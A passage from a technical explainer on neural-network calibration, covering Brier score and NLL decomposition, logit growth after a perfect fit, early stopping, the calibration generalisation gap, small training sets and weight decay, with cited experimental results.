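Lower is better in every column. The model that ignores the image has the best ECE but does much worse on the Brier score and NLL, as it should. In the last two rows, raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9% hardly changes the Brier score, because a squared distance has an upper limit, but it raises the NLL, which has no upper limit, by almost a third.

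Since both measures mix accuracy with calibration, a good score does not prove good calibration. The mixture can be taken apart, however. Dimitriadis and colleagues split the average score into three terms:

$$\text{score} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Uncertainty is the score of a forecast that always gives the overall frequency. Discrimination is how much better than this the forecasts would score after an ideal isotonic correction, and miscalibration is how much worse they score without that correction. For rain forecasts in Niamey, a leading European weather model had a Brier score of 0.266 (in the two-class form, which squares only the error in the probability of rain). This was 0.066 (miscalibration) − 0.044 (discrimination) + 0.244 (uncertainty). The model therefore did worse than always giving the average chance of rain, which would have scored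 0.244. Yet its discrimination was better than that of two of the three rival forecasts. Its forecasts contained useful information, but poor calibration outweighed the benefit.

The same reasoning explains why the ResNet had a better NLL on CIFAR-100 than LeNet, 1.50 against 1.66, although its ECE was more than three times as high. Its greater accuracy outweighed its overconfidence. Guo and colleagues then applied temperature scaling, which does not change accuracy. The ResNet's NLL fell to 1.04, while LeNet's fell only from 1.664 to 1.656. Overconfidence had therefore accounted for at least 0.45 of the ResNet's NLL.

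## Why training pushes confidence above accuracy

The ResNet that Guo and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 had a much higher NLL on test images than it needed to have, because training minimises the NLL only on the training images. Once a network labels all of those correctly, it can reduce that loss further by becoming more confident. This also makes it more confident about new images, including the ones it gets wrong.

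### Larger logits after a perfect fit

Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a logit of 2 and the other class a logit of 1 on every training image. It classifies all of these images correctly, each with 73% confidence. On test images it produces the same two logits but gives the larger one to the wrong class 10% of the time. Multiplying both logits by 2 or 4 leaves every predicted label the same but changes the loss.

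| Multiplier | Logits | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss | Signed gap on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.41 | −17 points |
| 2 | 4 and 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.33 | −2 points |
| 4 | 8 and 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.42 | +8 points |

The training loss falls at every step and would approach zero if the multiplier kept growing. The test loss is lowest at a multiplier of about 2.2, where confidence matches the 90% accuracy. Beyond that point, the loss on wrong predictions rises by more than the loss on right ones falls.

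The same holds for any number of classes. If the logits $z_j$ are all multiplied by *c*, the loss on an image of class *y* is

$$\log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-c\,(z_y - z_j)}\Bigr)$$

For a correctly classified image, every difference $z_y - z_j$ is positive, so a larger *c* shrinks every term in the sum. For a misclassified image, at least one difference is negative, and its term grows with *c*. Misclassified training images therefore limit confidence, and this limit disappears once the network classifies every training image correctly.

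A network can easily scale up its logits, because its last layer computes them by multiplying the previous layer's outputs by weights. Doubling those weights, and any constants the layer adds, doubles the logits.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) worked out how fast this happens in a linear classifier, whose logits are weighted sums of the inputs. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. If some choice of weights classifies all the training data correctly, then after *t* steps the weights are roughly

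$$w(t) \approx \hat{w}\,\log t$$

where $\hat{w}$ is a fixed set of weights whose boundary leaves the widest margin between the classes. The weights never stop growing, but they grow slowly, and going from a thousand steps to a million only about doubles them. The training loss shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*. If $\hat{w}$ misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss eventually grows at least in proportion to log *t*.

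The proof covers linear classifiers and, under strong assumptions, deep networks in which only one layer is trained. The paper also reports an experiment on an ordinary convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors called filters across the image. The network was trained on CIFAR-10 without regularisation for far more epochs (passes through the training images) than usual.

| Epoch | Size of weights | Training error | Training loss | Validation error | Validation loss |
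|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.1 | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.002 | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 0.00003 | 8.9% | 1.18 |

Between epochs 400 and 4,000, validation error hardly changed, but validation loss rose by half as the predicted probabilities got worse. The paper argues that this increase "does not actually represent the model getting worse" because the predicted labels were still improving slightly, which is fair if people use only the labels. If the correct predictions at epoch 4,000 contributed almost nothing to the loss, the mistakes had an average loss of about 13, equivalent to giving the correct class a probability of about two in a million.

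### Test loss rises while test error falls

Guo and colleagues saw the same split in 2017, in a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 with stochastic depth, a method that randomly skips layers during training. At epoch 250, they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, to a tenth. Test error and test NLL both dropped immediately. The NLL then rose over the rest of training, while the error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. They concluded that the network was overfitting the NLL without overfitting the labels, sacrificing the quality of its probabilities for accuracy.

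Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and tracked the correctly and incorrectly classified test images separately to see which group was responsible for changes in the average loss. The test NLL and ECE both rose after epoch 150, when the learning rate first dropped. The NLL of the correctly classified images kept falling, so the whole increase in NLL came from the misclassified ones. The network was becoming more confident about both groups, as in the two-class example.

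The appendix to *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* has reliability diagrams for the training images at four points in training. By epoch 300, the network classified every training image correctly. Over the next 50 epochs, the number of training images in the top confidence bin (96% to 100%) still rose. Since there were no training errors left, the loss could only fall further if the network's confidence increased.

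These observations fit the explanation, but some other cause could be driving both the larger weights and the overconfidence. Changing the loss is a more direct test. Mukhoti and colleagues tried focal loss, which multiplies the cross-entropy by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where *p* is the probability given to the correct class and the researcher chooses γ. Images that the network already classifies with high confidence then contribute very little, so larger logits reduce the loss by less. With γ set to 1, 2 or 3, the NLL of misclassified test images rose much less after epoch 150 than it did with cross-entropy. The last layer's weights were larger than the cross-entropy network's early in training but ended up smaller.

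Focal loss could also have changed what the network learned about the images. A small experiment in the appendix helps separate the two effects. The researchers trained a linear classifier with just two weights on artificial data, after flipping 10% of the labels. Cross-entropy and focal loss produced the same boundary between the classes, but cross-entropy produced much larger weights. The cross-entropy classifier was almost always more than 90% confident in its mistakes, while the focal-loss classifier was much less confident in its own. Since the boundaries matched, the difference in confidence came from the size of the weights.

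### What early stopping can and cannot fix

Recent work has found the same pattern in newer networks. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked three networks during training: a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a vision transformer (a network that cuts an image into patches and compares them with one another) on CIFAR-100, and the language model Llama3-8B, fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions. In all three, the expected calibration error (ECE) reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly.

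The ResNet's ECE was lower at epoch 60 than at epoch 200, but it was highest at epoch 40. Xie and colleagues also divided the images into those the network was confident about at epoch 60 and those it wasn't. With ordinary training, its confidence on the uncertain images kept rising until it nearly matched its confidence on the others. By the end of training, the scores were therefore much less useful for identifying hard images.

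Stopping training when ECE is lowest improves calibration but reduces accuracy. When Mukhoti and colleagues chose the version of their cross-entropy network with the lowest ECE on validation images, its test ECE improved, but its test error was significantly higher. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) gives a theoretical reason, using logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy. The paper separates calibration error from refinement error, the loss that would remain even after ideal recalibration, and shows that the two are lowest at different strengths of regularisation. It therefore proposes stopping when refinement error is lowest and correcting the confidence afterwards.

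Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) proved in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that stopping early can improve calibration when a linear classifier has more weights than training examples and the labels are noisy. If training continues until the weights settle on a direction, the test loss grows without limit and the calibration error does not vanish. If training stops at a suitable time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the number of examples grows. The proof does not give a practical way to find this stopping time, because it depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice.

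### Depth, width and Batch Normalization

Larger networks can fit their training images more closely, so they should be more prone to overconfidence. Guo and colleagues tested this in 2017 by training ResNets of different sizes on CIFAR-100. They varied the number of layers with 64 filters in each and, separately, the number of filters with the depth fixed at 14 layers. The expected calibration error (ECE) grew substantially with both depth and width, although even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.

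They also tested Batch Normalization, which keeps a network's internal values in a steady range during training. Adding it to a six-layer convolutional network raised the ECE, though accuracy improved slightly, and the result held at both low and high learning rates. Reducing weight decay also raised the ECE. The researchers could not say exactly how Batch Normalization affects the predictions, and wrote of their findings overall that "we cannot claim causality".

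Later work complicates the link with size. In *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026) trained 90 networks on CIFAR-100, with five random starts for each of 18 sizes. They varied only the width of two designs: a plain convolutional network called ScaleCNN, and MobileNetV2, which is built to run efficiently on small devices. The table shows a selection, and its last column divides the ECE by the test error because the error rate limits how overconfident a network can be.

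| Network | Number of weights | Accuracy | ECE | ECE as a share of test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleCNN | 22,000 | 41.7% | 1.3% | 2% |
| ScaleCNN | 307,000 | 66.5% | 7.3% | 22% |
| ScaleCNN | 1.2 million | 71.8% | 11.0% | 39% |
| ScaleCNN | 4.7 million | 75.3% | 8.2% | 33% |
| MobileNetV2 | 214,000 | 51.9% | 1.6% | 3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.4 million | 67.0% | 5.3% | 16% |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.0 million | 70.0% | 5.9% | 20% |
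| MobileNetV2 | 19.8 million | 70.2% | 7.2% | 24% |

MobileNetV2 behaves as the 2017 results would suggest. Going from 9.0 to 19.8 million weights raised its accuracy by only 0.14 points but its ECE by 1.3 points. ScaleCNN's ECE peaks at 1.2 million weights and then falls. Better accuracy doesn't fully explain the fall, because the ECE also shrinks as a share of the remaining errors. Alnemari and colleagues compare the curve to double descent, in which test error rises and then falls as networks grow, but they don't establish a cause. The study covers only one data set and two designs, which is too few to establish which pattern is more typical, but it shows that a larger network is not always more overconfident.

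The researchers warn against reading too much into the smallest ScaleCNN's low ECE. They suggest it is low mainly because the network's mean confidence (42.5%) is close to its overall accuracy (41.7%). This warning seems too strong. Matching averages would be enough to make the signed gap small, but an ECE of 1.3% leaves little room for large errors in any bin that holds many images, so the network is fairly well calibrated despite its low accuracy.

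### The calibration generalisation gap

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, proposed a way to bring network size, training time and the other influences under one explanation. They measured the ECE on the training images as well as the test images, and split the test figure into two parts:

$$\text{test ECE} \le \text{training ECE} + \bigl|\text{test ECE} - \text{training ECE}\bigr|$$

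The second part is the calibration generalisation gap. The inequality itself is simple arithmetic and would hold for any two numbers. What gives it content is a pair of empirical claims about networks trained with cross-entropy:

- The training ECE is close to zero.
- The calibration generalisation gap is no larger than the ordinary generalisation gap, the difference between test error and training error.

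If both are true, the test ECE can't be much larger than the ordinary generalisation gap. A network with 20% training error and 22% test error would have a test ECE of at most about 2%. A network with the same test error but no training errors could have a test ECE of up to 22%.

In their main experiment, Carrell and colleagues trained a small vision transformer to tell cars from trucks. They used the synthetic CIFAR-5m images, but gave the network only 10,000 of them, which it saw 100 times each. The network processed the images in batches, and the researchers looked closely at three points:

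- At batch 608, test error was still high, but the network was well calibrated on both training and test images.
- At batch 992, test error had fallen, but the test ECE had begun to rise. The network now made most of its predictions with a confidence of 90% or more.
- By batch 4,032, training error and training ECE were both approaching zero. Most test predictions were in the top confidence bin, and the test ECE was close to the test error.

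A second network of the same kind was then trained on new images in every pass, a million in total. The two networks had similar expected calibration error (ECE) on the test set until about batch 500. After that, ECE rose in the network that kept seeing the same 10,000 images and fell towards zero in the one that saw new images. Both networks were trained for the same number of passes, so the network's size alone can't explain the overconfidence, which appeared only when the network could fit a fixed set of images.

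The end point of the first run follows from the growth of the logits. If training continued forever after a perfect fit, confidence would approach 100% on practically every image, and all the predictions would end up in the top bin. The test ECE would then be

$$1 - \text{test accuracy} = \text{test error}$$

A network that is 100% confident in every prediction is as overconfident as its error rate allows, and its expected calibration error (ECE) on test images equals its test error. On the training images, its accuracy is 100%, so its ECE is zero. Real training runs stop before this limit. The 110-layer ResNet from 2017 had an ECE of 16.53% and a test error of 27.83% on CIFAR-100, so its ECE was about 60% of the maximum for that error rate.

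### How far the claims hold

Carrell and colleagues describe both claims as empirical and not universally true, and say they can't yet define precisely which settings the claims cover. They tested the limit on the calibration gap with several types of network, including ResNets, vision transformers and older convolutional designs. The limit held throughout training, and also in a ten-class version with 25,000 training images.

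Theory gives good reason to expect a low training ECE. Suppose a network gave 90% confidence to a group of training images and got only 70% of them right. Lowering its confidence on that group would reduce the training loss, and a well-trained network should already have made such an easy improvement. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved that if no sufficiently smooth adjustment of the predictions can reduce the loss by much, the predictions are close to calibrated, and that the reverse is also true. The theorem does not establish whether a given network has reached that state.

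Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, trained a small network with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and measured its calibration during training. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on the training set started low, rose and then fell again, which contradicts the suggestion by Carrell and colleagues that this error stays near zero throughout.

A perfect fit doesn't make the training ECE zero straight away either. When every training image is correctly classified, each bin has an accuracy of 100%, so the ECE is simply 100% minus the mean confidence. In the two-class example, that gives 27%, 12% and 2% for multipliers of 1, 2 and 4. The network is underconfident on its training images until the logits have grown large enough. Morosini and colleagues proved the general version of this. With *K* classes and *n* training images, all correctly classified,

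$$\frac{Q}{K} \le \text{training ECE} \le (K-1)\,Q, \qquad Q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-m_i}$$

where $m_i$ is the margin on image *i*, the correct class's logit minus the largest of the others. As the margins grow, *Q* shrinks towards zero and the training ECE must shrink with it.

The choice of loss also affects confidence. Morosini and colleagues trained some networks with squared error, which pulls the correct class's logit towards 1 and the others towards 0. With ten classes, softmax turns those target logits into a confidence of only *e*/(*e* + 9), or 23%, so a network that fitted its training images perfectly would have a training ECE of 77%. This happens because the squared error is applied to the logits, which then pass through softmax. Morosini and colleagues instead attribute it to squared error not being a proper scoring rule, but the Brier score is also a squared error and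 is proper. With softened labels, too, a good fit need not give a low training ECE, because the target confidence is below 100%.

The limit on the calibration gap is less well supported by theory. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) bounds the expected difference between training and test ECE using a measure of how strongly the model's outputs depend on which examples it was trained on. The bound supports the idea that memorising the training images harms calibration on new ones, but doesn't prove that the difference in ECE must be smaller than the difference in error.

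Even where the limit holds, it may be a poor guide to the actual ECE. Morosini and colleagues trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with four training procedures, two of which the table compares. Stochastic gradient descent estimates each step from a small batch of images. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much.

| Training procedure | Training error | Test error | Training ECE | Test ECE |
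|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0% | 24.8% | 0.0% | 8.1% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0% | 15.0% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Both networks are well within the limit. With sharpness-aware minimisation, the generalisation gap is about 40% smaller, but the test ECE is about 75% smaller. The test figures come from the point in training with the best validation result, so the networks may have become more overconfident later. If the claims hold, a small generalisation gap guarantees a small test ECE. A large gap allows overconfidence but doesn't guarantee it, and how overconfident a network becomes depends on how far training has pushed up its logits.

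## What happens when the training set shrinks

A small training set is easier to memorise than a large one, and a network trained on it makes more mistakes on new images. If networks become overconfident because they keep raising their confidence after fitting the training set perfectly, overconfidence should get worse as the training set shrinks. Experiments on CIFAR images mostly support this. Confidence falls when there are fewer training images, but accuracy falls much faster.

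### Fewer images in every class

In 2020, Zhao and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer ResNet with ten times the usual number of filters, on random subsets of CIFAR-100. The subsets held 5%, 10%, 60% or 100% of the training images, and the smallest had about 25 images per class. They trained every network for 200 epochs with the same learning-rate schedule and added shifted and mirrored copies of the images at every subset size.

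The network trained on the full set was already overconfident, and each cut in the data made it worse. Zhao and colleagues attributed this to accuracy, which dropped quickly as the training set shrank. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer ResNet and a different version of gradient descent, so the result doesn't depend on one network or one training procedure.

### Fewer images in half the classes

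Zhao and colleagues also cut 50 of the CIFAR-100 classes to a tenth of their images and left the other 50 alone. A single network learned all hundred classes together, so the small and full classes shared the same weights and the same number of training steps. On the test images, the two groups came out like this:

| Training images per class | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
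| About 50 | 39.6% | 72.8% | +33.2 points |
| About 500 | 84.1% | 90.9% | +6.8 points |

Accuracy was 44.5 points lower on the small classes, but mean confidence was only 18.1 points lower. The confidence scores reflected some of the extra difficulty. A mean confidence of 90.9% implies an error rate of 9.1%, and one of 72.8% implies 27.2%, three times as high. But the actual error rate rose almost fourfold, from 15.9% to 60.4%. Even if the implied error rate had risen by the same factor, the gap between confidence and accuracy would have widened to about 26 points, so most of the extra overconfidence comes from the higher error rate.

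The 33.2-point figure probably overstates the effect of scarcity alone, because the training set was also unbalanced. Suppose a picture looks equally like a small class and a full class. The full class has ten times as many training images, so a network that has learned the training set well will choose it with a confidence of 10/11, or 91%. The test set has equal numbers of both, so this choice is right only half the time. Zhao and colleagues grouped the test images by their true class, which puts all these mistakes in the small classes and all the correct guesses in the full ones.

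Another of their results fits this explanation. They cut half the classes to 5% of their size and corrected the network's confidence with a single temperature. When they grouped the predictions by predicted class this time, the calibration error fell for the full classes but rose for the small ones. A network that favours common classes predicts a rare one only when the evidence for it is strong, so those predictions may be right more often than their confidence implies. Lowering their confidence would then make their calibration worse. The experiment that shrank every class equally avoids this imbalance and points in the same direction.

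### A theorem about a rare input

Zhao and colleagues also proved that a smaller training set can make a classifier more overconfident. Their proof concerns a linear classifier with two classes and a limit *R* on the size of its weights. They constructed a world with only three possible inputs:

- **v**, which makes up half of all cases and belongs to class 1.
- **−v**, its mirror image, which makes up nearly all the rest and belongs to class 0.
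- **v′**, which points 45 degrees away from **v** but belongs to class 0. It turns up once in 20*n* cases, where *n* is the size of the smaller training set.

With at least 95% probability, the smaller training set doesn't contain **v′**. The classifier then reaches its lowest loss by putting all its weight along **v**. Since **v′** points partly in the same direction, its logit is about 70% as large as that of **v**, and the classifier assigns it to class 1, which is wrong. If *R* is large enough, it does so with almost 100% confidence. A much larger training set usually does contain **v′**. Training then tilts the weights so that all three inputs fall on the correct side of the boundary, again with almost 100% confidence. In symbols, for any small ε and a large enough *R*,

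$$\text{confidence} \ge 1 - \varepsilon \text{ for both}, \qquad \text{accuracy}_{\text{small}} \le 1 - \frac{1}{20n}, \qquad \text{accuracy}_{\text{large}} = 1$$

In the theorem, the larger set has 30*n* examples, but in the proof it has 50*n*. With 30*n*, the chance that the set contains **v′** is only about 78%, not the 90% stated in the theorem. The argument still holds with a somewhat larger set.

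The theorem is far from explaining the CIFAR results. It proves that at least one such world exists, but not how common such worlds are, and it does not cover deep networks. The effect it guarantees is also tiny. With *n* = 1,000, training on the smaller set lowers accuracy by at least 0.005 percentage points, whereas the two groups of CIFAR-100 classes differ by 44.5 points. In the theorem, confidence stays near 100% with either training set, but the real network was clearly less confident about its small classes. The proof does show one way for scarcity to cause confident mistakes, by leaving out the examples that would have corrected the boundary.

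### Poor accuracy without overconfidence

A network that makes more errors can be more overconfident, but not necessarily. In 2022, Carrell and colleagues measured error and calibration separately, in the same study that split calibration error into a training part and a generalisation gap. They trained eight networks to tell cars from trucks on fixed sets of between 500 and 10,000 synthetic CIFAR-5m images, for 100 epochs each. Test error was higher with smaller training sets, and test ECE rose almost linearly with test error. A version with all ten classes gave nearly the same result.

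They compared these networks with one that received new images in every epoch, as in their main experiment. Its test error passed through much the same range as it trained, but its ECE stayed at or below about 5%. It was therefore not badly overconfident, unlike networks with the same test error that had memorised a small training set.

The comparison is slightly uneven because the figures for the network with new images come from the middle of its training, when its logits had less time to grow. Carrell and colleagues report similar results using only the values from the end of training. Their experiment is the best evidence that the problem with a small training set is that the network fits the same few images repeatedly, which leaves it inaccurate and overconfident.

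The straight line is also consistent with the limit of very long training, where the network is fully confident in every prediction. ECE then equals test error, so cutting the data would raise both by the same amount. The CIFAR-100 network had not reached that limit, since it was less confident about its small classes.

### What else changes when the data shrink

Researchers can't change the size of a training set and hold everything else constant. *Small Data, Big Decisions* (Bornschein, Visin and Osindero, 2020) differs from the other two studies in what it holds constant. The researchers trained many kinds of network on subsets of CIFAR-10, ImageNet and two sets of handwritten characters, some with only a few images per class.

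| Study | Length of training | Settings retuned at each size | Held-out images for correcting confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 200 epochs | None | 5,000 at every size |
| Carrell and colleagues | 100 epochs | None | None |
| Bornschein and colleagues | Same number of steps at every size | Learning rate | Usually 10% of the available images |

A network trained on 5% of the images for 200 epochs takes a twentieth as many steps as one trained on all of them for the same number of epochs. Its weights have less time to grow, which should limit its confidence. The CIFAR-100 networks still became more overconfident, so the experiment may well understate how much a smaller training set increases overconfidence.

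Keeping the number of steps fixed has the opposite drawback. Bornschein and colleagues trained every network for as many steps as 50 passes through the full set, so a network with 5% of the images saw each one about 1,000 times. On small subsets of ImageNet, a 101-layer ResNet could reach zero training error within a few thousand steps. After that, its test error levelled off but its cross-entropy on new images rose. The researchers concluded that the networks were mainly "becoming unduly confident in their predictions", and fitting a temperature on held-out images removed this rise. Stopping every network at the same training loss would allow a fairer comparison than either rule, but none of the three studies did that.

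A small training set usually calls for stronger regularisation than a large one, so someone who keeps the old settings is testing the combined effect of less data and a poorly chosen penalty. Zhao and colleagues used one recipe at every size. Their results apply most directly to someone who takes a standard recipe for 50,000 images and runs it on 2,500, which is fairly common in practice. Someone who retuned the recipe might see less overconfidence. Bornschein and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each size, using the loss on held-out images, and still found overconfidence on small sets.

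Shrinking the network along with the data seems to matter less. Bornschein and colleagues found that a 101-layer ResNet needed about the same width to get close to its best performance whether it was trained on 10,000 ImageNet images or 1.2 million.

Augmentation, which adds shifted and mirrored copies of the images, makes a training set harder to memorise. Carrell and colleagues left it out because they wanted networks that fitted their training images easily, so their straight line may be steeper than it would be with an ordinary training recipe. Zhao and colleagues used augmentation and still found the extra overconfidence.

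Zhao and colleagues kept 5,000 validation images even when the network trained on 5% of the data, which made the validation set about twice as large as the training set. Few people with so little data would set aside that much of it. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026), which proposes a loss function for small data sets, does not use temperature scaling because its training sets are too small to spare validation images. If a network already labels all its training images correctly, fitting the temperature on those images would raise its confidence further, because the smallest available temperature gives the lowest loss.

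Shrinking the test set causes a different problem, because chance inflates the ECE more when there are fewer test images. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* proves that the ECE is most sensitive to test-set size when the set is small. For a perfectly calibrated network, cutting the test set to a twentieth of its size makes the spurious ECE about 4.5 times as large. If a researcher cut the training and test sets together, the measured ECE would therefore rise even if calibration stayed the same. Zhao and colleagues and Carrell and colleagues both avoided this by testing on 10,000 images throughout.

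### How uncertainty changes with the amount of data

More recent work has measured how unsure networks are at different training-set sizes. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, trained ResNets on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In their main experiments they left dropout switched on during testing, so that each run through the network used a different random selection of its units and gave slightly different probabilities. They measured how spread out the probabilities were by their entropy,

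$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability. The entropy of the averaged probabilities then splits into two parts:

$$\text{total uncertainty} = \text{average entropy of the single runs} + \text{disagreement between runs}$$

In most of the experiments, all three quantities fell as the training set grew, following a power law $N^{\gamma}$, where *N* is the number of training images and γ is negative. *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found the same kind of power law for the mean and variance of the test loss across many trained networks.

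Lower uncertainty means higher confidence, so these results agree with the CIFAR-100 experiment in showing that networks trained on fewer images are less confident. They don't show whether confidence falls far enough to match the drop in accuracy, because Rosso and colleagues did not compare their uncertainties with accuracy. The trends also depend on the training procedure. Disagreement between runs grew with more data under sharpness-aware minimisation, and the trend for vision transformers changed with the learning-rate schedule. The training-set sizes span only a fourfold range, from 25% to 100%, which is too narrow to show what happens with 25 images per class.

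Disagreement between separately trained networks is a better guide to how much scarce data reduces accuracy. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of 18-layer ResNets on only 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. Their test error was as high as 50% to 60%. When the two networks in a pair had the same training images but different random starting weights or image order, their error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the rate at which they disagreed on test images.

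Jiang and colleagues proved that the rate at which two networks trained on the same images disagree equals, on average, their error rate on new images if an ensemble (a large group of such networks that vote on each image) is calibrated. In their experiments, the ensembles were close to calibrated, although single networks are usually overconfident. So the uncertainty caused by having few images shows up largely as differences between networks. One network may be very confident that a picture shows a cat while another, trained on the same 2,000 images, is just as confident that it shows a dog, and someone who has only one of them can't see the conflict.

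### Small training sets and underconfidence

Strong regularisation can reverse the usual result. In *Likelihood-guided Regularization in Attention Based Models*, Salem and Kim (2025) trained vision transformers on 250, 5,000 and 15,000 CIFAR images. They compared three methods, each at a low and a high setting: dropout, dropconnect, which switches off individual weights instead of whole units, and their own method, which learns which weights to switch off.

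On CIFAR, dropconnect produced overconfidence with few training images and underconfidence with more, at both settings. This is consistent with the idea that a perfect fit removes the limit on confidence. A network can memorise 250 images even when dropconnect removes weights at random, but 15,000 are much harder to memorise, and its remaining mistakes on the training images keep its confidence down.

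On simpler pictures, networks trained on small sets could also be underconfident. Salem and Kim ran the same comparison on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, starting with training sets of 300 images. Their own method tended to be underconfident at every size, and dropconnect was underconfident at its high setting. With 300 digits, moving dropconnect from the low to the high setting cut its accuracy from 54.9% to 27.6%. Regularisation that strong stops the network from learning much, and a network that can't fit its training images is likely to have low confidence on new ones.

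These findings deserve some caution because Salem and Kim describe the calibration curves in words and give no ECE. They also report that, with 15,000 training images, dropout at the low setting reached 76.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 but only 59.1% on CIFAR-10, the easier task, which suggests a mistake somewhere in the CIFAR-100 runs. The more modest conclusion, that a fixed amount of regularisation can be too weak at one training-set size and too strong at another, doesn't depend on those runs.

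### Results outside CIFAR

The link between small training sets and overconfidence carries over best to classifiers that start from random weights and have few examples, like the CIFAR networks. Mohammadzadeh, Prachaseree and Lejeune (2022), in *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics*, tested this link on simulated columns under pressure. They trained classifiers on between 200 and 10,000 examples to predict whether a column would buckle, given 16 numbers describing the stiffness along it.

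For each type of model, more data generally lowered both the error and the ECE. For ensembles of ten networks, the correlation between error and ECE was 0.98, 0.73 and 0.98 on the three versions of the task, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For single networks it was weaker, between 0.61 and 0.85. Across all types of model it was only 0.52, so a lower error did not reliably indicate better calibration when comparing models of different types. The researchers suggest that extra examples may be better used for training than for fitting a temperature, which gave limited and inconsistent benefits on their data.

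*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) trained a text classifier on different shares of a set of examples labelled by a language model. The classifier's signed gap was +4.8 points with 5% of the data and +6.6 points with all of it, the opposite of what the CIFAR experiments would suggest. ECE showed no steady trend, with its highest value (9.6%) at 10% of the data and its lowest (4.1%) at 20%. A much simpler classifier that works from short sequences of words also did worse with more data, with ECE rising from 12.3% to 15.9%.

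The text result is weak evidence against the CIFAR pattern, because the differences between sizes were about as large as those between random starts. The classifier's temperatures were also refitted at every size, on a held-out slice that shrank to 14 examples at the smallest, so the scores reflect that correction as well as the training. The result is still a useful warning that doubling a training set may not improve calibration, and the paper recommends checking on held-out data from the setting where the classifier will be used.

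The clearest contrary result comes from astronomy. In *Strong Lensing Cosmology with Population-level Calibrated Neural Ratio Estimation*, Jarugula, Nord and colleagues (2026) trained a network on simulated pictures of gravitational lenses, which are galaxies whose gravity bends the light of galaxies behind them. The network uses 100 such pictures to estimate the universe's density of matter and the behaviour of dark energy. Its answers are ranges of plausible values, so overconfidence here means the ranges are too narrow and miss the true value too often.

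The researchers suspected that a shortage of training data was causing the overconfidence, and tested this with training sets of about 500,000, 1 million, 1.5 million and 2 million images. The fourfold increase brought no detectable fall in overconfidence. They can't rule out that a tenfold or larger increase would help.

This conflicts with the CIFAR experiments less than it may seem to. The lensing network has only about 104,000 weights, so even the smallest training set had almost five images per weight, and the network could hardly have memorised it. In simple linear classifiers, too, overconfidence depends on the ratio of weights to examples, and it is small when there are many examples per weight. The lensing network's overconfidence therefore probably has another source, possibly the way it combines evidence. It adds up its results from 100 lenses, so small errors in the same direction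 accumulate. Jarugula and colleagues reduced the problem by multiplying the sum by 0.175, as if the 100 lenses carried only as much information as 17 or 18.

Many people now fine-tune a network pretrained on a huge dataset, using a small set of their own data. The experiments with randomly initialised CIFAR networks did not test this case. When Rosso and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Phi-2 on two text tasks, its uncertainty stayed flat whatever the size of the subset. They suspect that the vast amount of pretraining data outweighed the new examples. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning on limited data worsens calibration only when it changes confidence more than correctness. A small fine-tuning set may barely change either, in which case the original network's calibration matters more than the number of new images.

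## What happens when weight decay is turned up

A network that has memorised its training images can keep lowering its loss by enlarging its logits. Weight decay counteracts this by shrinking the weights at every training step. Increasing it therefore reduces overconfidence up to a point, but researchers disagree about what happens beyond that.

### How smaller weights soften the probabilities

Gradient descent moves each weight *w* a small step against the gradient *g*, the slope of the training loss. Weight decay adds a second term to the step:

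$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(g + \lambda w) = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w - \eta g$$

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the penalty strength. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, each step shrinks every weight by 0.005% before the gradient moves it. Over one pass through 50,000 images in batches of 128, this shrinkage adds up to about 2%. The gradient offsets the shrinkage, but it weakens as the network becomes more confident about its training images, until the two effects balance.

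The balance is easy to work out for the two-class network described earlier, which labels every training image correctly and 90% of test images correctly. Its two logits differ by *c*, the multiplier that training can enlarge. If weight decay penalises only *c*, training minimises

$$\log(1 + e^{-c}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}c^2$$

and the minimum lies where λ*c* equals 1 minus the confidence. Any λ above zero therefore keeps confidence below 100%.

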